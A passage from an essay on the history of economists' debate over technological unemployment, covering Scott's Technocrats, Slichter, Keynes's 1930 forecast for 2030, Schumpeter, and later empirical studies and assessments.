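The Technocrats were more accurate in their other forecast, that half of the unemployed would still have no work if factories returned to their 1929 output. Half of the unemployed in 1933 made up about 12 per cent of that year's labour force. By 1940 American output had passed its 1929 level, but unemployment was still 14.6 per cent by Lebergott's estimate. Alexopoulos and Cohen recount in *The Media is the Measure* (2009) that President Roosevelt made a milder prediction in 1935, that a return to 1929 production would supply jobs for only about 80 per cent of the unemployed.

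Two things weaken this apparent success. The labour force had grown by about six million since 1929, so the economy would have needed more jobs even without new machines. The standard figures also include people on federal work relief among the unemployed. Darby, in *Three-And-A-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid*, counted them as employed, which lowers the rates for 1934 to 1941 by 4 to 7 percentage points. The rate for 1940 would then be between 8 and 11 per cent.

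The war reduced the remaining unemployment to 1.9 per cent by 1943. In 1944 only 670,000 people were looking for work, fewer than half as many as in 1929. The jobs that Scott's group had called permanently lost had returned or been replaced by others, even though industry was more productive than ever.

Wartime employment refutes Scott, but it does not prove the compensation argument, which predicts that cheaper goods and reinvested profits will create new jobs. During the war the government bought a vast share of output, and about eleven million people were in uniform. Neisser had warned both sides against drawing conclusions from the raw figures. He wrote that few people are ever seen falling towards the centre of the earth at 33 feet per second per second, yet nobody offers this as evidence against the law of gravity. To test the theory, an economist has to hold the other influences on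 employment constant.

The Second World War ended the public argument. EconoSpeak quotes Gregory Woirol's history of the debate, which found that by the late 1940s economists had largely accepted that no mechanism guaranteed displaced workers would find new jobs. Few people were worried by then because unemployment was low.

### Two attempts to hold other things constant

Miguel Morin's *The labour market consequences of technology adoption* (2016) studied American concrete plants in the Depression. Electricity let a plant do more with fewer workers, but busy plants also buy more power, so simply comparing plants by how much they used would mislead. Morin therefore used a difference in electricity prices between states. Electricity was already cheap in states that generated it from rivers, and its price fell slowly there. In states that relied on coal, it started out more expensive and its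 price fell much faster. Plants could not move to where power was cheap, because concrete is heavy and hardens quickly and has to be made near its customers.

Cheaper electricity raised output per worker but had no statistically significant effect on total output. Firms cut jobs, and electricity accounts for about 15 per cent of the fall in employment at these plants. Firms also lowered their prices, but demand for concrete was not elastic enough to prevent the job losses, much as in the top row of the invented plant example. The effects were stronger in counties where the Depression was deeper, which supports Mason's suspicion that a weak economy reabsorbs workers badly.

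Morin could not observe what buyers of cheaper concrete did with their savings, and he left open whether his result held for the whole economy. Michelle Alexopoulos and Jon Cohen studied the whole economy, measuring new technology by the number of new technical books in the Library of Congress catalogue each year from 1909 to 1949. They reasoned that publishers bring out manuals when an invention reaches the market. They then estimated how employment and unemployment changed in the years after an unexpected rise in the count.

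Alexopoulos and Cohen found no evidence that new technology significantly reduced employment. Electrical and automotive technology raised employment and lowered unemployment, and automotive technology explained almost 30 per cent of the variation in factory employment over six years. These results changed little when they allowed for the unusual years 1934 to 1939. Manufacturing machinery, the kind that Scott talked about most, had no clear effect on total employment. They suggest that the jobs created by building and repairing the machinery may have offset the jobs it eliminated.

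The two studies are compatible, since a concrete plant can dismiss workers while garages and power companies hire them. They also fit Dankert's account better than Scott's. But the national study has only one observation a year for about four decades, too few to rule out a modest loss of jobs. An average over the whole period also gives little indication of how long a displaced worker had to wait for another job in 1933.

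## The case that displacement was a real problem: Slichter and Keynes

Some economists believed that machines could keep people out of work for years, but did not expect this to bring down the price system. They had been using the term "technological unemployment" for almost five years when Howard Scott became famous.

### A new name for an old fear

The debate began with better statistics. In October 1925 the American Federation of Labor, the country's main trade union body, decided to tie wage demands to productivity, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics then revived an abandoned project to measure it. According to *Sumner Slichter and Emil Lederer* (Katselidis, Vouldis and Michaelides 2010), four major sets of productivity figures came out between May and July 1927. In some industries output per worker was rising while employment fell. Corey's figures show that the rise in productivity was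 sudden. American factory productivity rose by 48 per cent between 1899 and 1927, but by only about 4 per cent in the first twenty years, followed by 42.5 per cent from 1919 to 1927.

That October, The New Republic estimated in *Victims of the Machine* (1927) that factories employed about 10 per cent fewer workers than in 1919, and asked where the displaced workers had gone. Railways and mines were also cutting jobs, the farm population was shrinking, and the building trades still relied too much on skilled handwork to have absorbed many of them. The magazine admitted that nobody knew, because the country had no reliable unemployment figures. It wanted public labour exchanges and unemployment insurance. James J. Davis, the US Secretary of Labor, gave a speech that year on workers displaced by machinery, as Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) recounts.

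Sumner Slichter, a labour economist at Cornell University, probably coined the term "technological unemployment". His article "The Price of Industrial Progress", which Küsters and Schneider outline in *What is technological unemployment*, appeared in The New Republic on 8 February 1928. Slichter started from official figures that showed large falls in factory and railway employment. He thought the business cycle explained part of the unemployment but put more weight on technical progress. New methods had eliminated jobs before, he wrote, but violent booms and slumps had hidden the effect. He believed the business cycle was now under better control, so "the problem of 'technological' unemployment will be with us permanently". He considered lower wages, lower prices and easier credit as ways to create jobs, and found them all unsatisfactory.

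The crash of October 1929 showed that Slichter was badly wrong about the business cycle. His "permanently" seems to have meant something milder than Scott's forecast, closer to what Jerome described, a lasting pool of unemployed people whose members kept changing.

The evidence in 1928 was thin. Estimates of unemployment that winter ranged from 1.87 million (the Department of Labor) to 4 million (the Labor Bureau, Inc., in New York). According to *The new industrial revolution and wages*, a book of the period, serious unemployment gradually disappeared when business picked up in the spring. The book also quotes a more cautious editorial that The New Republic ran alongside Slichter's article. The editors wrote that workers might gain from machines in the long run, but that the short run "may continue for years".

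The idea spread quickly. On 26 February the *New York Times* ran the headline "March of the Machine Makes Idle Hands", which History News Network's *The Future of Work, a History* reproduces. In *Man vs Machine*, a November article about vending machines that threatened salesmen's jobs, Ebert (1928) wrote that the phrase "technological unemployment" had been invented for the new conditions. In 1929 a committee under Herbert Hoover asked for "continuing attention" to the problem. *Technological unemployment* (2019), a chapter on the history of the idea, counts the committee's report among the first documents to use the term, though Slichter and Ebert had used it the year before.

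*Unemployment in the United States*, a transcript of congressional hearings, records the economist Willford King saying in May 1930 that falling factory employment had "conjured up a new spectre", and that labour leaders, editors, several economists and at least one cabinet official had vouched for it. By the time of the Technocracy craze there was a small academic literature on the subject, and Time's *Letters, Jan. 9, 1933* (1933) listed articles going back to August 1929.

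### Slichter changes his mind, twice

Slichter soon retreated from his 1928 view. Katselidis and colleagues compare two of his later articles in the *American Economic Review*. In 1929 he called unemployment "primarily a price phenomenon". He argued that the public was reluctant to spend more on farm produce, factory goods, minerals and rail service, so employers in those industries cut costs by replacing workers. Wages had also risen relative to the price of machinery, and interest rates had fallen, which would have displaced some workers even without new inventions.

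By 1932 he had reversed this. He now held that labour-saving inventions were the root cause, because they made labour expensive relative to machines, and that wages moved too slowly for the market to correct the imbalance. He also rejected the strict compensation argument, because nothing guaranteed that the purchasing power a machine released would create as many jobs as the machine destroyed, and the new jobs might need different skills.

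Slichter proposed practical remedies that left the price system in place. He argued that firms introduced machines too fast because the rest of the community bore most of the cost, so he wanted employers to pay a dismissal wage to each man they permanently laid off. A firm that saves $50 a year by replacing a man gains at once if dismissal is free, but if it must pay him $200, it needs four years to recover the money and may prefer to retrain him for another job in the plant. Slichter wanted the payment to rise with age and length of service, so that lay-offs would fall mainly on younger men, who could change occupation more easily.

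A federal labour board would study new machines and might attach conditions to patents. Slichter favoured slight inflation to increase the total number of jobs, since he saw no practical way to reduce wages. He was wary of shorter hours, the remedy the Technocrats promised. Workers would want higher hourly pay to make up for the lost time, and he thought an industry could afford this only if it made large savings in overheads.

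### Keynes's "temporary phase of maladjustment"

The Cambridge economist John Maynard Keynes took up the subject in 1928, the same year as Slichter, when he tried out the ideas of *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) in talks, including one at Winchester College, a boys' school. He expanded his notes into a lecture in Madrid in the summer of 1930, and the *Nation and Athenaeum* published it in two parts that October. Because only one version reached print, Küsters and Schneider cannot tell whether the crash of 1929 changed his argument. He was not replying to Scott, who first presented his survey in public in June 1932.

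Keynes told his readers they were suffering from "growing-pains" rather than old age. He argued that technical efficiency had risen faster than the economy could absorb labour, and that the banking system had kept interest rates from falling as far as they should. He called technological unemployment a new disease, caused by the discovery of ways to save labour "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". By this definition, machines can keep displacing workers indefinitely without causing unemployment, as long as new uses for labour appear equally fast.

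Keynes called the problem "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He had set the near future aside to write about the next hundred years, so he did not explain how displaced workers would find jobs or how long they would wait. His claim that the trouble would pass was about as brief as Ackerman's later claim that reabsorption had stopped.

In 1938 Emil Lederer, a socialist economist who had fled Germany for New York in 1933, answered economists who called such dislocation temporary. "Human life itself is also temporary," he wrote, so economics should deal with whatever was vital to a single generation. According to Katselidis and colleagues, he also criticised Keynes for neglecting technological unemployment in the *General Theory* of 1936.

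### The forecast for 2030

Keynes predicted that in a hundred years the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high. If it grows at a steady annual rate *g*, then

(1 + *g*)^100 = 4 gives *g* ≈ 1.4 per cent

(1 + *g*)^100 = 8 gives *g* ≈ 2.1 per cent

These rates were modest by the standards of the 1920s. Keynes noted that American factory output per head rose by 40 per cent between 1919 and 1925, or nearly 6 per cent a year. He estimated that waste and confusion were costing Britain at most 7½ per cent of its national income, which left income at the level that full output would have reached five or six years earlier. This implies that potential output was growing by 1.3 to 1.6 per cent a year, so the lower forecast required little more than for existing growth to continue.

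The fifteen-hour week makes the forecast more demanding. Crafts (2021) estimates in *The 15-Hour Week* that British men worked about 48 hours a week in 1931. To live four to eight times better on fifteen hours, people would have to produce 13 to 26 times as much per hour, assuming the same share of them worked. Output per hour would have to grow by 2.6 to 3.3 per cent a year for a century.

Keynes expected people to choose shorter hours because he thought they could have enough. He divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever others have, and relative ones, which people feel only because satisfying those needs makes them superior to their neighbours. He conceded that relative needs might be insatiable, but he thought that once absolute needs were met, people would prefer to put their energies into things other than getting richer. He believed the struggle for subsistence could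 be over, or nearly so, within a hundred years if there were no important wars and no important increase in population.

Keynes thought most people would need some work to be contented, and that three hours a day would be enough. The Roots of Progress' *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday* points out that his fifteen hours a week were therefore not an estimate of the labour that production would require. People would share whatever work remained as widely as possible. Keynes imagined this as a lasting arrangement for a society that already had plenty, whereas Dankert accepted it as temporary relief.

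Keynes wrote of this future of leisure with "dread". He pointed to the wives of the well-to-do, who no longer had to cook, clean and mend but could find nothing more amusing to do. He expected something like a general nervous breakdown as leisure spread. He thought the idle rich were an early example of how everyone else would live, and he judged that most of them had failed disastrously at it.

### Keynes and Scott compared

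| | Keynes, 1930 | Scott's group, 1932–33 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gains | Enough to raise living standards four to eight times | Output per man up hundreds or thousands of times in showpiece plants |
| Timescale | A century of gradual change | Capacity already available; collapse approaching |
| Price system | Needed for at least another hundred years | Certain to break down |
| Working hours | Fifteen a week by 2030 | About thirteen a week at once |
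| Remedy | Peace, population control, science and saving; sharing the remaining work | Energy certificates in place of money, though Scott denied proposing a solution |

The two men agreed that labour-saving methods had outrun the creation of jobs, and that industry could eventually supply everyone's needs with a short working week. Such hopes were common. The Roots of Progress quotes Stuart Chase's *The Economy of Abundance* (1934), which collected other writers' estimates of how short working hours could become, including a two-hour day from the electrical engineer Charles Steinmetz.

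Keynes and Scott disagreed most deeply over compound interest. Keynes calculated that each £1 Francis Drake brought home from his raids on Spanish treasure in 1580 had grown into £100,000 of British foreign investment. He thought reinvested income paid for the machines that would end poverty. Scott saw interest as a claim on output that grew until nobody could pay it. Either can be true of a particular investment, since a loan may finance a productive railway or still be owed after the locomotives it bought have worn out. But Scott's conclusion requires debts to keep outgrowing the economy's ability to service them, and he had no good argument that bankruptcy, inflation or rising output would not prevent this.

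Keynes was also more patient with the existing system than he sounded. He called the love of money "a somewhat disgusting morbidity", yet he wanted to keep "avarice and usury" for another century because he thought nothing else would bring abundance. He rejected the view of "revolutionaries" that only violent change could help. That label fits Scott only in part, because he forecast collapse but claimed to have no plan for taking power.

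### How professional opinion moved

Woirol's history, in the passage that EconoSpeak reprints, identifies three periods in which economists largely agreed. From 1927 to 1929 they accepted the compensation argument. From 1933 to 1940 they relied on flexible prices to reabsorb displaced workers, so rigid wages could explain why workers were not reabsorbed. In the mid to late 1940s they agreed that reabsorption was not automatic, but by the early 1950s professional opinion had returned to the confidence of the late 1920s.

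Technocracy was famous for one winter, at the end of the unsettled years between the first two periods. Slichter, Lederer, Alvin Hansen and Rexford Tugwell, soon to be an official in Roosevelt's government, doubted that displaced workers would be reabsorbed smoothly, while Paul Douglas and Gottfried Haberler defended Say's law. This split may be one reason economists had no agreed answer to Scott.

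In *Business Cycles* (1939) the Austrian-born economist Joseph Schumpeter rejected the distinction between cyclical and technological unemployment. He thought that waves of innovation drove booms and slumps, and wrote that "cyclical unemployment is technological unemployment". As Küsters and Schneider explain, he counted job losses from every kind of industrial change as technological, even those in competing firms that had changed nothing. So a cotton picker who lost work because customers switched to other fibres was technologically unemployed.

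On this view, Scott was right to connect the Depression with technical change but wrong to infer that the jobs had gone for good. Schumpeter believed that the American economy had absorbed many more workers between 1920 and 1929 than innovation had displaced. He admitted that an individual's loss could be permanent even when it looked temporary in the statistics, because the next job might be less skilled or might not last. But his definition is too broad to be used to measure how much unemployment came from machines and how much from a banking crisis.

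Later economists have mostly accepted that technological unemployment can happen. Küsters and Schneider examined 133 articles that use the term in twelve leading journals and found that 97 stated or implied that it was possible, while only four denied it. Thirty-six treated it as having occurred, and their most common example was the United States in the 1920s or 1930s. Only eight discussed a permanent form of it, but 95 did not indicate how long it might last, so the survey gives little support to Scott's view but does not refute it.

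### How Keynes's forecasts have fared

Keynes's prediction about living standards came true despite a world war and a large increase in population, both of which he had assumed would not happen. Crafts finds that real output per head in Britain grew about 2.1 per cent a year from 1931, reaching 5.15 times its 1931 level by 2011. Econlib's *Some Questions on the Intriguing Twentieth Century* puts the American figure at 7.3 times the 1930 level by 2022.

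Working hours have not fallen nearly as far as Keynes forecast. British men worked about 2,500 hours a year in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011, whereas a fifteen-hour week would mean 780. One explanation is that people wanted new goods and to keep up with their neighbours. Keynes had recognised the power of relative needs, but he gave it little weight in his forecast.

Crafts adds that people took much of their leisure in retirement. A twenty-year-old man in 1931 could expect 4.7 years of retirement, and one in 2011 could expect 16.4. Saving for those years gave people a reason to keep working longer hours before they retired. Over a lifetime, a man's expected time for leisure and housework rose by 58 per cent, slightly more than the 53 per cent that Crafts thinks Keynes would have predicted. The comparison is speculative, because Keynes made no forecast about retirement and Crafts supplied his own.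 Leisure alone rose by only about 42 per cent, because men did more housework as more married women took paid jobs.

WID.world's *Past and future trajectories for labour hours, productivity, gender inequality* (2025) concluded that Keynes was broadly right that working hours fall as productivity rises. But the decline has been uneven across countries and social groups. The study also argues that standard economic theory overlooks power relations and women's unpaid work.

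Küsters and Schneider complain that writers who cite Keynes on technological unemployment often confuse his diagnosis of 1930 with his prediction for 2030. In the diagnosis he described people who wanted jobs and could not find them, whereas he predicted that people in 2030 would have enough and choose to work less. Long working hours in the twenty-first century therefore count against his forecast of leisure, but they are no evidence of whether the unemployment of 1930 was temporary.
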